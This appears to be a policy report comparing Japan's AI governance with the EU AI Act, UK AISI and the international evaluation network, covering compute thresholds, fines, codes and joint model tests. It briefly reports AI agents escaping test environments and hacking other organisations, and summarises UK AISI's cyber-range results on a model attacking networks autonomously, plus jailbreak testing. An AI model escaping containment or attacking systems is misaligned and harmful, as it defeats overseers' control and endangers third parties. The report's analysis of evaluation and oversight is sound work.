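A company can fall under the Act without having a European office. Article 2, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers "providers" wherever they are based, if they place an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market. A provider is roughly the firm that develops the AI, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. The article also covers firms outside the EU when someone in the EU uses their system's output. A Tokyo company that ranks job applicants on its own servers and sends the rankings to a subsidiary in Düsseldorf would therefore probably fall under the Act, even though it sold no AI in Germany.

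The European Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly for general-purpose models. Its *General FAQ* on these rules includes models offered through an API, as downloads, through cloud services or inside an app. It also includes a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

Companies that adapt someone else's model have fewer obligations. The Commission treats them as providers of a new model only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A Japanese firm could take an open model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations and use up to 10^24 more to teach it Japanese without becoming a provider of a new model. If it used more than that, it would have to document only its own changes and the new training data.

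### What the Act asks of general-purpose models

The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 operations (individual additions and multiplications). A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with one billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^22 operations, so even quite small models come close to the threshold.

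Every provider of such a model must write technical documentation for the authorities that covers the training process, data, computing resources and energy use. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it starts selling there. Developers of free and open-source models can be exempt from some of these duties, but not from the copyright policy or the training summary.

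A second group of duties applies to models with "systemic risk", whose abilities or reach could do serious damage across the European market. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. By the same rule of thumb, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens passes that threshold at about 110 billion parameters. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can also designate smaller models and must change the threshold when technical progress requires it.

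The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model should be exempt because it is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it tells the developer. If it refuses, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a developer can't safely wait for the answer before starting to comply. By most outside estimates, the leading American models passed the 10^25 threshold years ago, which should make the argument easier for a Japanese company whose model is only slightly above it.

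Providers of systemic-risk models, even open-source ones, must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce risks "at Union level", protect the model and the machines it runs on, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

### Enforcement and postponed duties

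The rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. The European Commission has had the power to enforce them only since August 2, 2026, according to its help pages for the Act. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales below €500 million could be fined up to €15 million, which could ruin a Japanese start-up. The offences listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* include giving incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information, ignoring corrective measures and refusing access for an evaluation. The European Commission's *Article 101* page adds that negligence is enough, so the Commission need not prove intent.

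Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies in December 2026 or January 2027, after they disclosed that AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent both companies requests for information and was assessing their replies.

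European lawmakers have postponed other parts of the Act. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, now start on December 2, 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products on August 2, 2028, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator. Some changes were less favourable to companies. New bans took effect on December 2, 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the AI Office gained a larger enforcement role.

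The delay came partly because companies did not yet have technical standards showing how to comply, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. It gave Japanese makers of hiring software more time, but not Japanese developers of general-purpose models.

### Codes, comparisons and joint statements

The Hiroshima code of conduct and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models have much in common. Developers who follow either code are expected to look for risks, test for them, secure their models and tell others what they found. The Hiroshima code has 11 broad items that apply to developers of advanced AI anywhere. The EU code is much more detailed, with chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models and a chapter on safety and security for those with systemic risk.

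The Hiroshima and EU codes differ most in their legal effect. The Hiroshima code has none in Japan or Europe, so a company that neglects its promises risks only embarrassment. Companies describe their own practices in the reports they publish through the OECD. Signing the EU code is voluntary, but the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the amended text of the law, says that providers may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance. Most of the relevant developers have signed. A signatory that ignores its commitments would lose its simplest defence against a fine.

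The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) produces "crosswalks", which match the provisions of one framework with those of another so that a company can see where two governments ask for the same thing in different words. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes a plan to standardise the method and apply it to guides and test datasets from many sources. The institute has also studied joint certification of AI and consulted accreditation and standards bodies in Germany and France. In a study with Kyoto University that drew on the EU AI Act, it examined how conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets set requirements, can serve as evidence that a law is working.

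None of this binds a regulator. A crosswalk can save a compliance team weeks of reading, but the company still bears the risk that the Commission will interpret a provision differently from J-AISI.

Ministers and commissioners discuss AI rules in the EU–Japan Digital Partnership Council. At its meeting in Brussels on May 5, 2026, they agreed to encourage more governments to support the Hiroshima principles and to try to align their positions at the United Nations. On regulation, the council's *Joint Statement of the fourth meeting* (2026) acknowledges only the importance of cooperating "to enhance mutual understanding of governance frameworks".

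In the same statement, the EU and Japan set more ambitious goals for other technologies. For internet-connected devices, they want to work towards "potential mutual recognition" of their cybersecurity schemes, so that a product approved under one might pass under the other. They also raise possible mutual recognition of electronic signatures. They are further ahead on personal data. The EU has already decided that Japan's protections are adequate, which makes it easier for companies to transfer data there, and talks on extending the decision to universities and research have concluded. The two sides can evidently agree on recognition when they want to, but they have not yet said that they want it for AI.

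The statement creates no legal duties. The Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the fourth meeting* (2026) is a copy sent to member states beforehand, and it is labelled "NBI", which apparently stands for non-binding instrument. The leaders' summit of July 2025 created no legal duties on AI either. The two sides reaffirmed their commitment to the Hiroshima process there, according to CADE's *EU and Japan deepen strategic digital, cybersecurity, and AI cooperation*.

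The EU and Japan have been slow to reach even a modest working arrangement on AI safety. In May 2025 they promised to sign an administrative agreement on AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU and Japan deepen AI cooperation under new digital pact*. That September the EU's justice commissioner said in Tokyo that the AI Office was exploring an arrangement with J-AISI, according to Sakamaki's *EU aims to strengthen cooperation with Japan on AI, digital regulations* (2025). In May 2026 the two sides again committed to signing, and Agence Europe's *EU and Japan seek to strengthen cooperation on data exchange* still described an agreement on AI safety as something for the future. They do not appear to have signed it since. Singapore's AI safety institute has had an arrangement with the AI Office since November 2024, covering information exchange and joint testing, according to Connected Automated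 Driving's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024).

The delay probably hurts Japan's oversight more than its trade. The Commission, unlike J-AISI, can legally demand documents about American frontier models. But EU authorities must keep what they receive confidential, so J-AISI benefits only if the two sides agree to share information or test models jointly. Even then, European access would only partly replace American cooperation. The Commission's power covers models offered in Europe, and the US order of June 12 took Fable 5 off sale there as well.

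Technical standards are the one area where Japanese work could eventually gain legal force in Europe. When European standards bodies write a "harmonised standard" for the AI Act and the Commission accepts it, a company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities assume it meets the duties the standard covers. A standard from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, does not have this effect on its own, but European bodies can adopt it or borrow from it.

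J-AISI staff support Japan's participation in the ISO committee on AI, including work on ISO/IEC 42007, a framework for assessing whether AI systems conform to requirements. They also chaired the committees that drafted two related Japanese national standards. In Europe, they discussed progress on the AI Act's harmonised standards with the chair and vice-chair of the committee that writes them. The May 2026 statement welcomed closer links between Japan's national standards committee and CENELEC, one of the European standards bodies, with the aim of making the Japanese committee a "companion" member. That should give Japan earlier information and a better chance to comment, but European bodies still make the decisions.

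### Does the EU accept any Japanese report or test?

No Japanese report or test automatically counts as compliance with the EU AI Act. If the developer of a general-purpose model neither follows the approved code nor meets a harmonised standard, it has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The developer could submit its Hiroshima report or results from J-AISI's open-source test tools as part of its case. The Commission would treat them as evidence from the company, and the Japanese government's support would not oblige it to give them special weight.

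High-risk systems come under different rules. Some need approval from a "notified body", an independent assessor authorised by a European government. According to the European Commission's *Article 39* page, assessors established under another country's law can do this work only if that country has an agreement with the EU. The May 2026 statement mentions no such agreement with Japan for AI. Recital 127 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39 Conformity Assessment Bodies of Third Countries*, supports mutual recognition of assessment results, but a recital only explains a law's purpose, so the EU and Japan would still have to negotiate an agreement.

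### One model in Tokyo and Paris

Suppose a Japanese company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, keeps the model private, and plans to sell API access in Tokyo and Paris from early 2027. The rule of thumb gives 6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion, or 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold. The company can calculate this before training begins, so its duty to notify the Commission could arise long before it sells access in France.

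A company can launch an AI system in Japan without notifying anyone. The AI Promotion Act requires it to cooperate with government measures but sets no penalty if it doesn't. It must also obey ordinary laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. The business guidelines and J-AISI's testing guides recommend further steps, and the company can choose whether to publish a Hiroshima report.

| Task | Tokyo | Paris | Does the work count twice? |
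|---|---|---|---|
| **Telling the authorities** | No duty to notify | Notify the Commission within two weeks | No |
| **Local representative** | Not needed | Appoint one in the EU before launch | No |
| **Technical records** | Good practice under the guidelines | Compulsory, including computation and energy use | Mostly; the company adds what the EU form requires |
| **Adversarial testing** | Recommended in J-AISI's guide | Compulsory | Yes, if the tests also cover risks in Europe |
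| **Security** | Recommended | Compulsory for the model and its hardware | Yes |
| **Serious incidents** | No duty to report under the AI Promotion Act | Report to the AI Office | The internal log does; the report does not |
| **Training data** | Explain its origin within reason | Publish a summary on the EU template | Partly |
| **Copyright** | Broad exception for AI development | Policy that respects owners' opt-outs under EU law | Often not |
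| **Public safety report** | Hiroshima report, voluntary | No substitute for the EU duties | Some of the text |

A company that has attacked its own model, recorded the results and fixed the weaknesses can reuse much of that work when it releases the model in France, though it may need extra tests in French or for risks that J-AISI's guide treats lightly. It still has to appoint a representative, submit a notification and complete a template for the EU, but these formalities should be fairly cheap for anyone who can afford to train a model of this size.

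Copyright is an exception to this compatibility, and it can be expensive for developers. Japanese law lets them train on protected works without permission, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the works' content and the training does not unfairly harm the owners. EU law lets owners opt out by reserving their rights, and the AI Act requires developers to have a policy for identifying and respecting those reservations. A company that collected its data under Japanese law alone may have included works whose European owners had opted out. It cannot simply remove them from a finished model. It would have to retrain, stay out of Europe or accept the legal risk, so it needs to consider EU law before it collects any data.

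The company can also reuse EU paperwork in Japan more easily than Japanese paperwork in the EU. It can base its Hiroshima report largely on its EU documentation, and the Diet's committees have asked the Japanese government to accept Hiroshima reports in place of domestic ones where possible. A Japanese report has no recognised status in the EU. Bird & Bird therefore advise companies in both markets to build to the EU's detailed requirements first and then adapt to Japanese guidance as it changes.

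### The case for pluralistic interoperability, and the objection

In CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, Hiroki Habuka argues for Japan's approach, which he calls "pluralistic interoperability". Because countries have different values and legal traditions, he argues, they should connect their rules without trying to make them identical. The EU's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and documentation, largely match the elements of Japan's business guidelines. But European authorities can act when a company skips a required process, while Japanese enforcement depends on whether harm has occurred under an existing law.

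Habuka traces part of the difference to culture. He says Europeans see AI strictly as a human tool and worry when it judges people, while the Japanese are more comfortable relating to it as an equal. This explanation is hard to test, and business lobbying may explain as much. His practical argument, which doesn't depend on culture, is that a Japanese copy of the AI Act would have imposed European costs on every domestic company, including those that never sell abroad.

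Events since he wrote have strengthened that argument. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the standards were not ready, and a Japanese copy of the Act passed in 2025 might well have run into the same problem. Bird & Bird note that the EU had earlier had to add a whole category to its draft law after ChatGPT arrived in late 2022. Ministries can respond to such changes by revising guidelines, which is much faster than amending a statute in parliament.

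CSIS presents the Hiroshima code and its reporting scheme as a success for interoperability, but gives no example of a regulator accepting a report that a company wrote for another government. So far the approach has produced a shared vocabulary and similar checklists, which are useful, but no legal recognition.

The main objection is that Japan ends up following rules it did not write. Anu Bradford, in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), explained how the EU can set world standards without anyone's agreement. Companies adopt its strict rules to sell in its large market, and apply them everywhere when making two versions of a product is impractical. The theory fits AI models unevenly, because a company can easily prepare separate documents for Tokyo and Paris but will rarely train a large model twice. European copyright rules could therefore determine what goes into a model sold mostly in Japan,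 even though the Diet deliberately chose a more permissive law. Japan also has no vote when the Commission changes the 10^25 threshold or when the EU's Court of Justice interprets the Act.

The objection is correct about exporters, but copying the Act would not have given Japan a vote either, though it might have made recognition easier. The EU's decision on personal data rests on a finding that Japanese protection is essentially equivalent to its own, and an AI law without penalties would have difficulty meeting a similar test. Japan has in effect accepted a lower chance of recognition in return for more freedom at home. That seems reasonable while few Japanese companies sell large models in Europe, but less so if more do. For high-risk systems, Japanese experts have until December 2027 to influence standards that are still being written and will have legal force in Europe.

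## What do the British institute and the international network give Japan?

Britain can offer Japanese overseers experience, because UK AISI has tested many frontier models that other governments have not. The two countries also work together in the Network, whose ten members compare ways of testing advanced AI. Japan could use both relationships to learn about frontier models without going through the US government, but only if its partners are free to share what they know.

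### UK AISI and its test of Mythos

UK AISI is the best-funded government body of its kind. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint from September 2026 puts its annual budget at about £66 million, compared with $10 million for CAISI, its American equivalent. The British government gave UK AISI £240 million in 2025, enough for just over three and a half years at that rate. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to join from research groups or companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Japan AI Safety Institute estimates that UK AISI has about 200 staff in total, roughly three times as many as CAISI.

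The UK AI Security Institute has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Its best-known result came from its April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

In the first kind, a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each challenge tests a single skill, but a real attacker has to combine many steps, so UK AISI also built "cyber ranges", simulated networks for a model to attack from start to finish.

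One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure provides little evidence of how well it could attack industrial machinery.

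The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on the ranges. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who paid for more computing could probably do better. But the ranges were easier than many real targets because they had no defenders and few defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

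A month later the institute tested a newer version, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, because no model had finished that range before.

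UK AISI has also had trouble keeping its forecasts up to date. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The change raised the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though this may be a one-time jump.

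The April evaluation was useful to Japan because Japanese ministries and banks did not get Mythos until June 2. Before then, they could read a detailed account from a public body with no model to sell. But the evaluation did not settle whether Mythos could breach large banks, which are presumably among the better-defended targets, and this was the question that most concerned Japan's financial regulator. Japanese officials could not rerun the tests with the banks' defences in place, because they had neither the model nor the British test ranges.

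UK AISI's access to models is voluntary too. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 without first giving it to the institute, the first major model it had missed this way, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Trump administration then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until American officials had reviewed them. It dropped the request in October, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to a letter from the institute's director quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*.

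### What Japan and Britain have signed

Prime Ministers Keir Starmer and Sanae Takaichi signed the main agreement, the Frontier Technology Partnership, in London on June 14, 2026. It covers about a dozen fields, from quantum computing to nuclear decommissioning, and creates no legally binding obligations. In the UK government's text, *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership*, the leaders say their countries will be "AI makers and not just AI takers".

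Only one sentence concerns the two institutes. In it, the governments promise to work through the Network to deepen cooperation between J-AISI and UK AISI "in driving forward the science of AI evaluation". They also commit to promote the Hiroshima AI Process, set up a high-level dialogue on AI, carry out joint research on AI for science, and help Japan host the AI summit that will follow Switzerland's in 2027.

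No clause gives J-AISI access to a model or to UK AISI's unpublished results, or provides for joint tests or staff exchanges. Britain may not be free to offer much more. The developers own the models and set the terms for submitting them, and UK AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to the column in Mint. UK AISI would probably need a developer's consent to share unpublished findings with J-AISI.

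The leaders signed two days after the US Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had presumably settled the wording by then, and the text contains no plan for such a cutoff. It mentions the need for "a stable and safe AI supply chain" and for diversified suppliers. That could cover models, but it directly follows a passage on AI chips, which Japan and Britain can do more about than models.

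The two governments went slightly further on October 9, when their joint committee on science and technology met in Tokyo, with ministers from both sides attending for the first time. An accompanying fact sheet says the institutes will deepen cooperation on evaluating AI models and sharing information, according to *日英科学技術協力合同委が東京で13回目 初めて閣僚級が出席、量子・AIなど15分野の協力を列挙* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article. The June agreement's clause on the institutes did not mention information sharing. The new wording does not specify which information they will share or whether it includes anything confidential. The committee will review progress when it meets in Britain in 2027.

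The same article shows that Japan and Britain have gone much further on cybersecurity. Since January 2026 they have recognised each other's security requirements for internet-connected devices, which Japan and the EU still describe only as a possibility. They are also discussing whether to recognise each other's cybersecurity certificates for companies. There is less to recognise in AI, because neither country requires a certificate for a frontier model. Good relations with Britain therefore save a Japanese developer little paperwork, and the main possible benefit is knowledge.

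Some of that knowledge is available without an agreement. UK AISI publishes Inspect, a free software framework for running AI evaluations. When J-AISI planned its own test software, it decided to reuse open-source tools such as Inspect and concentrate on the specifically Japanese parts, according to *JAI-Trust* (村上, 2026), a presentation by J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami. She also says that J-AISI is trying to become an organisation that can evaluate AI itself, as UK AISI does.

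Britain has made more specific promises to some other partners than to Japan. *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* (UK AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes a partnership that includes joint testing and shared access to models, though both governments have changed since. *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (Cabinet Office, 2026) provides for sensitive reports to pass through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Japan is not a member. In May 2026 Australia signed a memorandum that allows for staff exchanges, according to *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology).

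| Britain's partner | Testing | Information | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States (2024)** | Joint tests and shared access to models | Research insights | Transfers of experts |
| **Australia (May 2026)** | Joint work on best practice | Frontier capabilities and research findings | Exchanges possible |
| **Canada (October 2026)** | Coordinated evaluations under consideration | Risks and capabilities, with Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports | Exchanges under consideration |
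| **Japan (June and October 2026)** | Cooperation on evaluation, partly through the Network | Sharing promised, content unspecified | No provision for the institutes |

Australia signed while its institute was still being set up, so Britain doesn't reserve closer terms for experienced testers. Japan could reasonably ask for staff exchanges as well. A few J-AISI engineers working in London for a year would learn things they couldn't get from a published guide, such as how to tell whether a model has failed a task or the test software has broken. They would still have to respect the developers' confidentiality.

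J-AISI signed its own memoranda with Anthropic in October 2025 and OpenAI in May 2026. The first covers the exchange of information and best practices on evaluation methods, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025). The institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026) describes the second as an agreement to exchange views on safety evaluation and explore possible cooperation, including on cybersecurity. Neither published summary mentions a right to test models before release.

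### Is Japan one of Britain's "middle powers"?

In late April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said the country would work on AI security with other "middle powers" to help shape a technology that the United States and China dominate. She told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from UK AISI after its Mythos evaluation. In Reuters' account, she named France, Germany and Canada as examples, but not Japan.

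Her list was not exhaustive, and Starmer signed the partnership with Takaichi less than seven weeks later, so Japan's absence was hardly a rejection. But the partnership doesn't mention a group of middle powers, and under it the institutes cooperate through a Network that includes the United States. Japan therefore has a bilateral relationship with Britain and shares membership of the Network with it, but has no confirmed place in any smaller group that might act independently of the United States.

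Such a group might not act very independently anyway. Kendall insisted that working with Britain's peers should not weaken its relationship with the United States, home to five companies that control about 70% of the world's AI computing power. Japanese ministers have the same concern about Japan's own relationship with the United States.

The plan has also outlasted a change of prime minister in Britain. Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer, wants Britain to act as an "honest broker" on AI. In early November, Corin Robertson, the incoming British ambassador to Tokyo, called for closer cooperation with Japan on AI and semiconductors, Jiji Press reported in *Next British Envoy to Japan Calls for Stronger Cooperation on AI* (2026). She indicated that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to promote international cooperation on the safe use of AI. Japan is a G20 member, so it will have a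 say there whether or not Britain counts it as a middle power.

### How the Network began and why it changed its name

The Network grew out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where ten countries and the EU declared that they wanted to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Japan was among them, according to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The United States then convened the founding meeting in San Francisco in November 2024 and chaired the group in its first year.

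The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but have no separate seats, while Kenya joined without signing it. Since the founding meeting, members have met in Paris, Vancouver, San Diego, India and, in July 2026, Seoul, usually alongside an AI summit or a large research conference.

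The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator the same month. J-AISI's annual report says that members agreed on the name in San Diego that December. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on December 9, confirms both changes and places the meeting in the previous week. Hersey and Yoo (2025) had reported both changes a day earlier in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*. Murakami's slides give different dates, November 2025 for Britain's role and February 2026 for the new name. The February date may come from the meeting in India, when members released their first joint document on evaluation under the new name.

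The British government explained the new name as a "re-focus" on long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name in February 2025, and the Trump administration had dropped "Safety" from CAISI's name in June. The new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay in the network, because governments that disagree about regulating AI can still agree on how to measure what a model can do.

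The American body CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and in February 2026 it said it would keep using the Network to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for sound measurement science, according to the standards agency NIST (2026). The Network's new name did not change its work much, because members had concentrated on test methods from the beginning, as their joint exercises show.

Britain coordinates the Network, a more modest role than a chair might have. The British government says it will help shape the members' work on measurement, and UK AISI described the position as a role for 2026. The change is mildly favourable for Japan because Britain also has the strongest testing institute outside the United States.

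### The three joint tests

Members carried out the first exercise for the San Francisco meeting in November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led it and chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its "closed-domain" hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes when it should be answering from a text it has been given. The main lesson was that small differences in method and in the model's settings could change the results considerably, so two institutes could test the same model and report different scores.

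J-AISI took part in the second exercise, which Singapore led. It covered ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The testers gave more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The prompts covered five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and resistance to "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and human speakers of each language checked them.

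The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), found that safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. The automated grader's reliability also varied, and the grader sometimes disagreed with the human reviewers. The participants concluded that translators should adapt prompts to the local culture, testers should try the grader's instructions on difficult cases, and human reviewers needed clearer guidelines.

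This exercise has the most obvious value for Japan. A model can refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Japanese, and an American or British team that tests mainly in English could miss the problem. J-AISI can also help its larger partners with this work, since native speakers who know Japanese law and customs can notice when a translated prompt sounds unnatural or when a grader has mistaken a polite evasion for a refusal.

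The third exercise tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps and use tools such as a web browser. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the other, on cybersecurity. J-AISI again took part. The testers used both downloadable and closed models and took their tasks from public benchmarks. Members discussed the results of the second and third exercises in Vancouver in July 2025.

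Testers of agents have to examine the whole sequence of actions as well as the final answer. An agent might complete a harmless task but send a customer's details to the wrong person. It might also fail a hacking task only because the test software crashed, and a careless tester would then record the model as safe. The participants therefore concentrated on how to run such tests and drew few conclusions about the models themselves. They produced no ranking that a Japanese regulator could use to decide which agent a bank should avoid.

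The three exercises gave Japan practice and some influence over methods, which should help if it later gets access to stronger models elsewhere. None of them let J-AISI examine a frontier model before its release, and the first two used models that any institute could download without asking the developer.

### Guidance on evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises eight points of agreement that the members published in February 2026. The members agreed that evaluators should first decide what they want to find out, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, state how uncertain their results are, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. Evaluators should also consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures, a point that reflects the second joint exercise. The members did not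 agree on how flexible report templates should be or how much evaluators should disclose.

Fuller guidance followed in July, when the members met in Seoul. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. The members started with these evaluations because new outside evaluators are likely to run them first. According to the Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the guidance is intended for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

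The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists four tasks for evaluators. They need to set an objective and choose suitable benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out the model's full ability, and keep proper logs so that they can find errors. The third task, capability elicitation, is easy to get wrong. UK AISI found that models got further on its cyber ranges when they could use more tokens. If J-AISI ran the same test with a tenth of the British token budget, it could get a lower score and wrongly conclude that the model was less dangerous.

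Several members also wrote about questions that the guidance left open. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a complete AI system as well as the model inside it. France's advised evaluators with limited resources to identify the decision their work will inform and to start with quick tests that show whether a longer one is worthwhile. This advice suits J-AISI, which has about 30 staff. The EU's AI Office and the Canadian institute also contributed posts, according to the Canadian one, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* That post does not list J-AISI among the contributors, although J-AISI's director has made international coordination one of the institute's four main tasks.

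The guidance is voluntary and does not yet cover the abilities that alarmed Japanese banks in the spring. Mythos was worrying because it could carry out a long attack on its own, which a tester cannot measure by grading answers to separate questions. The network's members plan to focus particularly on agents in their next documents. Japanese companies that use chatbots can already benefit from the July guidance, but Japan still has to rely mainly on UK AISI's published work and on the American testers for assessments of autonomous hacking.

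### What the Network can and cannot do

The Network rests on a statement of intent and has no legal powers, so it cannot compel a developer to submit a model. Each member relies on its own country's law and its own agreements with companies. The European Commission's power to demand access to models comes from the EU AI Act and does not extend to the other nine members. The Network also does not oversee standards for containing dangerous models or keep a register of serious incidents. In October 2026 about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body that would do both, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

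Membership does not entitle Japan to confidential findings. The group shares methods and general lessons, while each institute keeps what it learns from developers under its own agreements. The Canadian institute's post recommends openness about methods but also "selective disclosure", withholding details that could help someone build a weapon, attack a computer system or bypass a model's safeguards. That is reasonable in a public report, but a government often needs those details to protect its own banks, and the members have announced no secure channel for sharing them across the whole group. Britain and Canada use the Five Eyes for that purpose. Japan would need a similar arrangement with Britain, and the October promise to share information could be a starting point.

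The Network could probably survive an American withdrawal. Britain already coordinates it, and Singapore has led much of the testing. The reports on the second and third exercises list participants from every current member except the United States, so the other nine have shown they can complete a joint test without an American team. They could keep writing guidance and testing any model they could download or buy access to.

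However, the remaining members would lose CAISI's expertise, and the July guidance already builds on a document by NIST, CAISI's parent agency. They would also have less influence with American developers when asking for early access to closed models. The Network therefore protects Japan better against losing American expertise than against losing access to American models.

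## How much can Japan's own AI Safety Institute check by itself?

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) cannot yet evaluate frontier models on its own, according to the government. In a set of slides from April 2026, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) concluded that it lacked the people and equipment to build test tools or carry out evaluations. J-AISI had mostly written guides for companies. Three months later, the cabinet gave J-AISI the task of judging how well advanced models can hack.

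### Legal position

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) has no regulatory powers. *Post Election Japan*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes it as an expert body that issues neither fines nor approvals. J-AISI's July 2026 overview lists three roles: supporting the government, acting as a hub for AI safety work in Japan, and building international consensus (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026).

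If J-AISI found that a model on sale in Japan could help attackers, it could only warn the ministries and give technical help with an Article 16 investigation. Such an investigation can lead to advice but not an order. In November, a government working group proposed safety duties and enforceable orders, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

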